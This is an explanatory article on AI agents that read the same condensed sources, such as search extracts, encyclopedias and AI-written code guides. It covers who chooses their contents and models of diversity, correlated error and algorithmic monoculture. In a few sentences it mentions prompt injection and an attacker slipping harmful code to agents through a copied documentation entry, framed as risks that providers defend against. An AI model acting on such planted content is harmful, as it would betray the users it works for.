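# When many AI agents read the same summaries: who chooses the contents, and what happens to diversity and error

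## What it means for many agents to read the same digest

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps and looks things up along the way. It often reads condensed material instead of primary sources (the original documents, datasets or reports). This material might be a search extract of a few hundred words, an encyclopedia article, or a software guide that another AI system wrote. It is a shared digest when people or machines produce it once and many agents read it in place of the primary sources. The arrangement is older than AI, since newspapers have long printed the dispatches of a few news agencies instead of sending their own reporters.

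Shared digests raise three questions. The first is who decides what a digest includes, which is often hard for outsiders to find out. The second is whether relying on the same digest narrows the range of views that agents pass on, though it might widen that range if the digest is broader than what each agent would have found alone. The third is whether a fault in the digest spreads to every agent that reads it.

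### From a question to an answer

A language model learns from text during training, and its knowledge stops where that text ends. For anything newer or more specific, agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches outside text and places it in the model's input before the model answers. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) treats training and retrieval as separate pipelines, because a model may look up different sources from the ones it learned from.

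Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, gives an example in which the model is asked when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date" and receives the Wikipedia article on Shannon, with its address, text and date of last update. It answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation that can include up to 150 characters of the article. The example lists one search, 6,039 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 931 of output.

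The answer in that exchange comes from a Wikipedia article, not a birth record. Wikipedia's editors had already condensed the biographies into that article long before the question was asked, and the search system then selected it from the web. Text is left out at several stages of this process.

The earliest point of selection is the index. A search engine works from its own stored record of part of the web, and a page outside that record cannot appear in an answer. Some agents read only stored pages. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, the coding agent Codex by default takes its web results for local tasks from a cache that OpenAI maintains, and does not fetch live pages. This is for security, because a live page can contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack the agent that reads it. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar setting for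 certain business, school and government customers, and warns that coverage varies by site, language and region. Website owners also shape the index by blocking crawlers or licensing their text to particular companies.

Ranking then limits which pages an agent sees. The search service described in Exa's *Search API guide for coding agents* returns up to ten results by default, though developers can request up to 100. An agent on the default setting doesn't receive the page ranked eleventh.

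The service then cuts the pages down to extracts. The search company Brave described this step in unusual detail in its launch post for the LLM Context service (updated June 2026). An ordinary search on Brave's index selects the pages. Software breaks each page into "smart chunks", such as passages of prose, table rows, pieces of code, forum comments or video captions. A ranking system scores the chunks for relevance to the query, and the service returns the highest-ranked ones, up to a token limit that the customer can set. Brave's documentation also lists an adjustable relevance threshold and re-ranking rules that let a developer promote or demote sources. Brave and whoever configured the agent therefore share control over what is included.

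Some agents trim the text again. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes a short program that filters the search results before they enter its input. Each agent writes its own filter, so the resulting digest is not shared with other agents.

An extract cut to fit one query is a borderline case of a shared digest. Two agents that ask the same service the same question will probably read much the same passages, but they may not if they word the question differently. Either way, they share the index, the ranking and the rule for cutting extracts. An encyclopedia article is a clearer case, because it was condensed in advance and every reader gets the same words.

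### The kinds of digest in use in 2026

Search services built for agents are probably the least familiar kind. Parallel's *AI search API* (2026) defines the product as one that returns dense excerpts, structured data and citations "instead of the raw links a human search returns". For most tasks, Exa recommends returning "highlights", the passages of a page most relevant to the query. For an extra charge, it also uses a language model to summarize each page. These services may rely on fewer indexes than their number suggests. Brave describes its own index as one of only three independent, global-scale indexes in the Western world, and says it supplies most of the largest AI companies. Brave has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is even roughly right, many agents from different makers draw on the same few indexes.

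Volunteers write Wikipedia, and anyone can inspect each edit and the arguments about it. A language model writes Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Klonick and DiResta reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia appeared not to have updated a single article since April 24. By one estimate they give, AI systems had cited its pages roughly 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. An agent that reads one of these pages gets no signal that corrections have stopped.

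The third kind serves programming agents. DeepWiki, made by the company Cognition, is a collection of AI-written guides to code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project. According to Cognition's *DeepWiki MCP*, any agent can connect to the public guides for free and without logging in. It can list the topics in a guide, read the guide, or ask a question and get an AI-written answer, which condenses the material a second time.

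Cognition, unusually, documents who decides what a DeepWiki guide covers. By default, an automatic planner chooses the pages, and Cognition acknowledges that the planner can skip whole folders of a large repository. The project's owners can override it with a file that lists the pages they want. The software then writes exactly those pages, up to 30 for ordinary customers and 80 for enterprises. If the owners forget to list a folder, the guide omits it, and agents that read only the guide won't see it.

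Google's rival product differs mainly in how it keeps up to date. In *Introducing Code Wiki*, Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) say that their system rewrites a project's guide after every change to the code, and that the attached chat assistant uses the guide as its knowledge base.

Context7, from the company Upstash, stores snippets of software documentation with descriptions added by language models, and it influences which of several competing sources an agent uses. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) describes how the service listed both the official documentation for Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, and a copy under someone else's name. The two entries had the same quality score, 82.2, and almost the same number of snippets. An attacker could use such a copy to slip harmful code to agents. Upstash therefore added a reputation rating, based on factors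 such as the publishing organization's age and number of followers, and the agent then chose the official version. The quality score itself comes from language models that grade how well each source answers common questions. This grading, which Upstash admits is imperfect, is an editorial judgment made once and passed to every agent that asks about Next.js.

### Why agents read digests

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, and irrelevant text makes its answers worse. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports how two of the company's models did on two tests of difficult web research, with and without the filtering step described above. Filtering raised scores by about 11 percentage points on average and cut the input by 24%. On BrowseComp, where the agent must find one deliberately obscure fact, it raised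 the score of the stronger model, Opus 4.6, from 45.3% to 61.6%. Each agent did its own filtering, so the results show that condensing helps but not whether all agents should read the same condensed text.

Price also matters, because Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the retrieved text as input, both during the search and in every later turn of the conversation. Long pages therefore cost more the longer the agent works. The agent can write a program to filter them, but writing it also uses tokens, and with Opus 4.6 the price-weighted token total rose. A service that condenses the pages beforehand spares the agent that work. *Extraction Parameter for POST /v1/search*, a documentation page of the search company You.com, lists a surcharge of $1 per 1,000 for full pages and describes the shorter highlights as sized for agents that must limit their token use. Speed is another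 reason to use such a service. Brave says that nine in ten calls to its extract service finish in under 600 milliseconds.

### Same model, same sources, same digest

Suppose five agents investigate why a bridge collapsed, and all five blame corrosion. This could happen in at least three ways. The agents may all run on the same model, which has a learned tendency to name corrosion whatever it reads. They may run on different models but all have read the full report of the only inquiry, which blamed corrosion. Or the inquiry may have blamed both corrosion and a design error, but the agents all read a summary that left out the design error.

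The five answers look identical in each case, but each case needs a different remedy. Changing the model helps if the model was the cause, and sending the agents to the full report helps if the summary was. If there was only ever one inquiry, only a second inquiry will help.

Writing on the subject often treats these causes as one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns of "monocultures" in which most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives. This warning is mainly about models, though the passage also mentions the information that agents retrieve. Brave, by contrast, is betting that the retrieved text matters more than the model. In its own test on 1,500 real queries in November 2025, its assistant, which runs on a cheaper open model, won 49% of its pairwise comparisons on average, against 24% for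 ChatGPT. Grok, from xAI, did better than both. The products differed in model, index and instructions, so the test can't show which difference caused the results.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, come closer to separating the causes, because they had the same models answer both from memory and with retrieved text. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, split the answers into single claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity, which they borrowed from ecology, is

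D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that falls in group i. The result reads as an effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims give 4. If one claim makes up 97% of the total and three others 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

Answers from memory scored about 940 for diversity on average, and retrieval added about 657, which is evidence against the idea that retrieval narrows what models say. Diversity also rose over time in most model families. Still, every model's answers were less diverse than the results of a plain Google search. The top 40 pages for a topic averaged 3,110, while the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Retrieval added more diversity for countries whose search results were themselves more varied (a correlation of 0.73), so more varied sources seem to lead to more varied answers. The models drew on paragraphs from 20 web pages per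 topic, which the researchers partly shuffled to vary the input, so the results might be quite different for agents that all read one fixed summary.

### Two kinds of diversity

Wright and colleagues measure diversity by pooling all of a model's answers on a topic. The pooled figure can rise because each answer contains more claims or because the answers differ more from one another. This distinction is important for shared digests. Within-answer diversity is the number of distinct views or sources in a single answer, while between-agent diversity is how much the answers or sources of different agents differ.

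Suppose there are five agents and a disputed question with five serious views, A to E. At first, each agent finds a different source and reports the one view in it. Then all five switch to the same digest, which describes four of the views.

| | Each answer contains | Views per answer | Difference between agents | Views across all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate sources | A, or B, or C, or D, or E | 1 | complete | 5 |
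| One shared digest | A, B, C and D | 4 | none | 4 |

Diversity within each answer has risen fourfold, but diversity between agents has fallen to zero. A person who consults one agent is better informed than before, but view E no longer appears in any answer, so asking a second agent would not recover it. A study would show an improvement if it counted only the views per answer, and a collapse if it only compared agents.

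Neither number matters much when a question has one correct answer. If five agents all give April 30, 1916, as Shannon's date of birth, their agreement does no harm, and a sixth agent with a different date would only add an error. Variety is useful when the evidence can be read in more than one way, when the answer depends on values, or when the common answer might be wrong and someone needs to notice.

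### Concentration and overlap

Studies of AI search mostly count sources, because sources are easier to count than views. Concentration is the degree to which citations go to a few sources. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures it by adding up the squares of each source's share of citations. If an AI system cites five websites twice each, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If it cites one website five times, another twice and three others once each, the index is 0.32. The maximum is 1, when every citation goes to a single website.

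The Gini index instead measures inequality, by dividing the average gap in citations between pairs of sites by twice the average number of citations per site. It is 0 for the even split and 0.36 for the uneven one. The two indices can disagree badly. A system that cites only two websites, equally often, has a Gini index of 0, which indicates perfect equality, but a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.50.

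The usual measure of overlap between two systems is the Jaccard index, the number of sources they share divided by the number that either one used. If one agent cites sites a, b, c and d and another cites c, d, e and f, they share two out of six, or 0.33. The index also depends on how many sources each agent cites. If one agent cites two sources and another cites the same two plus eight more, the index is only 0.2, even though the second agent cited everything the first did.

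Two systems' citations can be highly concentrated and still overlap very little. One system could take nearly all its citations from Wikipedia and another from Grokipedia, leaving them with almost no source in common. An error in either encyclopedia would then mislead only the users of the system that cites it.

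## Models of groups that learn from one common source

Agents that read the same digest can all pick up the same error from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among agents that looked separately. Statisticians, political theorists and economists worked out how much weaker long before AI agents existed, mostly by studying voters, expert advisers and social networks. Their models show how much copying a group can tolerate, though not how often agents copy a digest in practice.

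### The effective number of opinions

Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate a city's population, and someone averages their estimates. Each estimate's error has variance σ², the average squared size of the error. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the variance of the average is σ²/1,000.

Now suppose that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Each error then has a part that all the agents share, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging n agents shrinks the private part to (1 − r)σ²/n, but it leaves the shared part untouched. The variance of the average is

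σ² [r + (1 − r)/n] = σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 agents and r = 0.2, the effective number of independent agents is about 5. Ten agents already count as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8, so the last 900 add almost nothing. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the group is.

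*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of systems that combine several AI models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling of 1/r for panels of language models that act as judges.

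*Hidden Clones* also proposes giving each model family a single vote. If the models in a family share nearly all their errors, they provide about one independent opinion, so counting every model's vote gives larger families too much weight. The change makes no difference when all the families are the same size. The same reasoning suggests that a hundred agents that all read one digest should count as closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred.

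### A jury that reads a digest

Averages suit questions about quantities. For questions with one right and one wrong answer, the standard model is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*).

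If 101 independent agents are each right 60% of the time, then on average about 61 of them are right on a given question, and the majority is right on about 98% of questions.

Now add a digest that is right 80% of the time. On each question, each agent copies the digest with probability q and otherwise works out its own answer. An agent's accuracy becomes

0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.2q

This rises steadily with q, so a developer who wants the most accurate single agent should have it copy every time.

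If the digest is right, each agent is right with probability q + 0.6(1 − q), which is never below 0.6, so the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. If the digest is wrong, only the agents that didn't copy it can be right, so each agent's chance of being right is 0.6(1 − q). This drops below one half once q exceeds one sixth, and the majority of a large group is then almost certainly wrong.

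| Chance of copying (q) | One agent is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 87% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 80% | 80% |

At q = 0.2, the larger group does worse than the smaller one. When the digest is wrong, 48% of the agents are right on average. Among 101 agents, more than half are still right by chance about a third of the time, which makes the majority correct. Among 10,001 agents, this almost never happens.

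These losses matter only if someone pools the answers. A person who consults a single agent is better off if it copies, because its accuracy rises from 60% toward 80%. Small panels also benefit from copying, since a majority of five independent agents is right only 68% of the time and it takes 17 of them to match the digest. In larger groups, copying makes each agent more accurate but the group's pooled answer less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar effect among firms that adopt the same hiring algorithm.

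The threshold of one sixth comes from the agents' own accuracy, p. The general formula, which Dietrich and Spiekermann take from earlier work on opinion leaders, is 1 − 1/(2p). Agents that are right 90% of the time can copy on up to 44% of questions before a wrong digest makes a large majority wrong, while agents that are right 51% of the time can copy on only 2%. The digest's accuracy doesn't affect the threshold, but it determines how often the majority errs once copying exceeds it.

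Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a version of this threshold for questions with several possible answers. Copying must stay below D/(1 + D), where D is the margin by which the agents, without copying, favor the right answer over any wrong one. In the jury above, D is 60% minus 40%, or 0.2, so the threshold is again one sixth.

### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Karge also converts copying into a correlation, which makes it possible to compare the jury with the effective-number formula. If d is the digest's accuracy and a is an agent's accuracy after copying, then

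r = q² d(1 − d) / [a(1 − a)]

At q = 0.2 the correlation is only 0.028, but that is enough to make 10,001 agents equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

Even that figure leads to an overestimate of the majority's accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates this accuracy from the effective number by treating the vote count as a bell curve. For this jury, its formula gives about 96%, but the true accuracy is 80%. The vote count here has two peaks, one around 68% correct when the digest is right and one around 48% correct, just below half, when the digest is wrong.

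According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), the economist Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majority is right. A study that reports only how often agents' errors coincide therefore can't show how reliable their majority is.

*Odds Law* (2026) states that in a large group whose agents judge independently once their shared circumstances are fixed, the majority errs exactly as often as those circumstances push the agents' accuracy below one half. If a common source adds noise but never pushes accuracy that low, the majority still converges on the truth, though the correlation slows it down. This is why, in the jury example, copying on 10% of questions does not harm a very large group.

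### Opinion leaders and common causes

Agents that read the same digest can make the same errors even if they don't copy it outright or communicate with one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. Safeguards prevent the advisers from talking to each other, but they all read the same public evidence. If that evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will wrongly predict growth. Other common causes can also link their errors, such as a mistaken theory they share or even a headache brought on by the weather.

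Advisers who see the same evidence may well judge it independently of one another, but this doesn't guarantee that a larger group will be more accurate. When the evidence is misleading, each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding advisers makes a wrong majority more likely.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which larger groups do better but never become infallible. The theorem requires voters' accuracy to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. The jury that copies on 20% of questions doesn't meet this condition, because its agents are 48% accurate on a fifth of the questions and never 52% accurate. This explains how the larger jury in the table could do worse.

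Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, disputes the assumption that a common influence always destroys independence. In one example, an opinion leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is the 0.6 × 0.6 that independence requires. In another case, voters who do not defer to a leader in this way are right only 55% of the time. Following a better-informed leader can therefore make voters more accurate while leaving their votes independent.

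The example works because the two voters are either both right or both wrong when the leader is wrong, but tend to err on different occasions when the leader is right, and these patterns cancel out. Agents that read the same digest have no obvious reason to err in this way. Estlund accepts that the result fails for "blind partial deference", in which a voter follows a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten but picks the exceptions no better than at random. To stay independent, voters must add some judgment of their own, for instance by recognizing the newspaper's blind spots. An agent would do the equivalent by checking the digest against primary sources and rejecting it mainly when it is wrong.

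A reliable digest may give agents less reason to check it. *Are good leaders truly good*, a paper from the University of Tokyo, concludes that good opinion leaders may, paradoxically, be bad for a democracy's collective judgment, because a reliable leader's followers come to hold correlated beliefs. In the jury example, agents would have no reason to copy a digest that was right 55% of the time, and their majority vote would still be right 98% of the time.

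The structure of influence matters as well as its strength. Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who begin with no information and repeatedly adopt or oppose the views of people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. Networks dominated by a few highly connected hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly met their neighbors. They also cite the economist Marcus Pivato, who showed that large groups can still find the truth if the average dependence between voters shrinks as the group grows. Local influence can meet this condition because each new voter is connected to only a few others, but a digest that everyone reads does not, because it ties each new reader equally to all the existing ones.

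Language models share enough errors to make these models of group learning relevant. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but a simple majority also gives the weaker models' answers the same weight as the best model's. The benchmark didn't vary what the models read, so it doesn't show how much a shared digest would add to the correlation.

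A better voting rule can recover some of the loss. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks where a committee must approve or reject each case. Adjusting the number of votes needed for approval reduced errors, weighted by their seriousness, by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of the reduction came from accounting for how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections are, which doesn't require knowing the correlations. In their model, a majority's error rate still can't fall below a certain floor, however many agents vote.

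### Groups that average one another's opinions

Jury models describe a single vote, but people talk, read and revise their views many times, and a digest may draw on what its readers have written. The usual starting point for studying this is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person begins with an estimate of an unknown number. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, and the weights never change.

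The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains DeGroot's result that, under mild conditions, everyone converges on the same number. This consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's weight, which economists call influence, depends on how many people listen to that person, how closely they listen, and how influential those listeners are.

Suppose everyone gives 10% weight to one commentator and 90% to their own current view. The commentator gives 10% weight to the public's average view and 90% to the commentator's own. Half of the final consensus then comes from the commentator's first estimate, whether the public numbers ten people or ten million. In general, the commentator's share is a/(a + b), where a is the weight people give the commentator and b is the weight the commentator gives the public's average view.

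In the model in Golub and Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), each person starts with an independent, noisy signal of the truth. As the society grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. A commentator whom everyone follows violates this condition. A small group that gets too much attention from everyone else can also prevent a society from learning the truth, even if no single member stands out.

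If the starting errors are independent and equally large, the consensus is as accurate as the average of 1/Σsᵢ² independent estimates, where sᵢ is each person's share of influence. The denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied to influence instead of citations. For a million people with equal influence, this effective number of opinions is one million, but with the commentator it falls to about four.

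In this model, whether a popular source is a problem depends on how much of its content originates with the source. If the commentator gave the public's average a weight of 90% and their own view 10%, their share of influence would fall from a half to a tenth, even though the public relied on them just as much.

### An AI aggregator that learns from its readers

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot's model. They call it an aggregator, because it holds no information of its own and only combines what people believe. It works in a loop with three steps:

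1. The aggregator takes a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Its "training weights" represent how heavily each group features in its data.
2. It moves its output part of the way toward that average. In symbols, the new output is ρ times the old output plus (1 − ρ) times the average, so a low ρ means fast updating.
3. People average one another's beliefs as before, but now also give some weight to the aggregator's output. The changed beliefs enter the aggregator's next average.

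The simple average of everyone's initial signals is the best estimate anyone could make from them. The learning gap is the distance between this average and the belief people finally settle on. A gap of zero means that every signal counted equally, though the shared belief may still be wrong if the signals happened to be poor.

Most of the results concern a population with a majority and a minority, in which people have more contact with their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. In the model without AI, the majority then has 76% of the influence, rather than the 67% that would match its share of the population, because its members keep hearing their own views repeated.

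An aggregator can reduce this distortion or add to it. In one example, everyone gives the aggregator a weight of 30%, and it moves halfway toward current beliefs in each round. If its training weights match the sizes of the two groups, the majority's influence under the model's equations is about 71%, which is closer to the ideal. If the majority makes up 90% of its training data, the figure is 84%, which is worse than having no aggregator. In this population, any training weight on the majority between about 44% and 76% reduces the distortion.

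Nobody who builds an aggregator knows exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weight improves learning across a whole range of populations. Their main theorem shows that some range of weights does if the aggregator updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but practically none do if it updates faster. A fast aggregator closely follows current beliefs, which its own earlier output has shaped and which already give the majority too much weight, and it feeds that distortion back to the public. A slow aggregator responds to a longer history of beliefs, which weakens this feedback loop.

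The test is strict because a weight must work for every possible level of reliance on the aggregator in each group. The theorem also assumes a wide range of segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must include societies where links within groups are more than 40 times as likely as links between them, although the paper calls these conditions sufficient but not necessary. When a population's features are known, some training weight always helps, however fast the aggregator is, so the theorem doesn't show that a fast aggregator harms any particular society.

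Favoring the minority in the training data is not enough either. When reliance on the aggregator is low, this helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. It overcorrects in a well-mixed society, where there was little distortion to begin with, and in a highly segregated one, where the two groups have too little contact to correct the aggregator's tilt.

### One global aggregator or several local ones

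The second half of the paper replaces the single question with two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. Each topic has its own local aggregator, which learns only from the group that knows the topic and has more readers in that group than in the other. The paper's examples include local newspapers and professional bodies. Under these assumptions, local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator always makes learning worse on at least one topic.

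In the proof, the learning gap on a topic is 0 if the consensus draws only on the group that knows about the topic, and 1 if the consensus ignores that group. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so a group's influence is the same on both. If the majority has 76% of the influence, the gap is 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. Changing the weights can shift the gap from one topic to the other, but the two gaps always add up to 1. With local aggregators, each topic has its own weights, and the sum falls below 1.

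So the result depends heavily on the rule that a global aggregator can't vary its weights by topic. A search engine ranks sources separately for each query, so it could favor pharmacologists on drugs and engineers on bridges. An encyclopedia can have different editors for each field. In the model, these would count more like local aggregators, even if one company or foundation ran them. The result is therefore a reason to avoid using the same mix of sources for every topic, but not necessarily to avoid large shared digests in general.

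The model leaves out several other features of real digests. People receive no new evidence after the first round, so no reporter or researcher can correct a mistaken consensus. Reliance on the aggregator is fixed, so nobody trusts it less after catching an error. The aggregator handles numbers, so it can't omit a caveat or misread a source as a language model can. This is one reason other researchers run simulations with actual language models. The model also has only one global aggregator. Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition between several global aggregators, or mixtures of global and local ones, to future work.

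The most important limit for studying diversity comes from DeGroot's original model. Everyone ends up with the same belief with or without an aggregator, so the model can't show that AI eliminates lasting disagreement. It can show only whose information shapes that shared belief.

### Ready-made advice and the supply of new knowledge

All these models take the information as given and describe how well a group uses it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, also models where the information comes from. In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People learn about their own situation through effort, which also adds a little to the general knowledge. For example, a patient who reads up on a rare illness may write down something useful to other patients.

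When AI gives people good advice about their own situations, they have much less reason to make the effort to learn. They make better decisions today but add nothing to shared knowledge, and no individual has an incentive to take that loss into account. In the model, if people cut back their effort sharply and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice about individual situations remains good. More accurate advice can therefore raise welfare up to a point and then lower it.

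By contrast, better pooling of the general knowledge that people produce always raises welfare in the model and makes a collapse less likely, because general knowledge makes people's own effort more worthwhile. An encyclopedia that gathers what people have found out would thus be beneficial, while a service that answers readers' particular questions so well that they stop investigating could do harm. Many AI search products do both, and whether they help or harm in the model would depend on how much less their users investigate for themselves.

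## Models of algorithmic monoculture and the replies to them

In jury and averaging models, everyone wants the same answer and nobody loses when someone else finds it. But employers choosing from the same applicants compete, because only one of them can hire the best. Algorithmic monoculture means that many such decision-makers use the same algorithm, and polyculture means that each uses its own. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with only one crop.

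### Two firms and one shared ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm relies on an imperfect ranking, either from its own recruiter or from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its own list.

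Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the vendor, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the vendor does so 60% of the time. The model's equations then give the average value of a firm's hire:

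| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever the other firm does. It gets 6.41 instead of 6.21 if the other firm keeps its recruiters, and 6.19 instead of 6.14 if the other firm buys the ranking. Both firms therefore buy it and get 6.19 each, although they would have got 6.21 each if both had kept their recruiters.

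The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the vendor, the average value of the first hire rises from 7.14 to 7.39, but the average value of the second falls from 5.27 to 5.00. The firm that hires second now takes the runner-up from the same list, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Both firms overlook the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the vendor and 11.6% of the time with recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

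Their general proof requires two assumptions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still worth more on average than its second. The other is that a firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

A firm whose rival uses the vendor prefers its own recruiter if the vendor is only as accurate as the recruiter, because an independent opinion is worth more than a second look at the same list. If the vendor is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the vendor. At some accuracy in between, it is indifferent. Two firms using the vendor then do only as well in total as a firm that hires first using a recruiter plus a firm that hires second using a recruiter, after a rival using the vendor. Two firms using recruiters do better than that, because the second one faces a weaker competitor. If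 the vendor is very slightly more accurate than at the point of indifference, both firms strictly prefer it, but they are worse off than if both used recruiters.

The effect is small and occurs only when the vendor is slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, the vendor must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm would keep its recruiter, and above it both firms gain from sharing. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, there is no loss.

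### Many firms and many applicants

The gap can be much larger in a big market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm sees a noisy estimate of an applicant's true value. Under monoculture all firms see the same estimate, and under polyculture each firm gets an independent one. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. All firms end up with the same cutoff and make offers to every applicant whose estimate is above it, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

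Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if the one shared estimate is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, only the highest of their estimates has to be above it. This is a good test of applicants' true values. Suppose those values range from 0 to 1 and the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The error in a single estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The highest of 25 estimates is too high by 0.46 on average, but this error has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Because the overestimate is about the same for nearly everyone, the highest estimates put applicants in almost the right order.

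As the number of firms grows, firms in a polyculture come to hire only the best applicants, no matter how noisy each firm's judgment is, while firms in a monoculture keep making the same share of mistakes.

This result requires very large errors to be rarer than under an exponential distribution, as they are under a bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that long-tailed noise, in which a few estimates are wildly wrong, has the opposite effect. With enough firms, any applicant may get a wildly high estimate from one of them, so hiring is in effect random.

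Applicants may judge monoculture differently from firms. Under monoculture, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone who is hired goes to their first choice. Sending more applications doesn't help, whereas under polyculture each application is another chance at a lucky estimate, which favors people who can apply widely.

### Whether shared parts cause shared failures

Real firms often use different systems built from the same parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that such systems will tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, the expected share failed by both is 1%. If the observed share is 3%, the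 measure is 3.

In their first experiments, they trained models on data such as German credit records and US census surveys, to predict things like whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample or each learned from a separate sample of the same dataset. Models that shared a sample generally had more failures in common, though their overall error rates hardly changed. An audit of each model's accuracy would therefore have missed the difference. Checking racial groups would have missed much of it too, because the overlap was greater for individuals than for groups.

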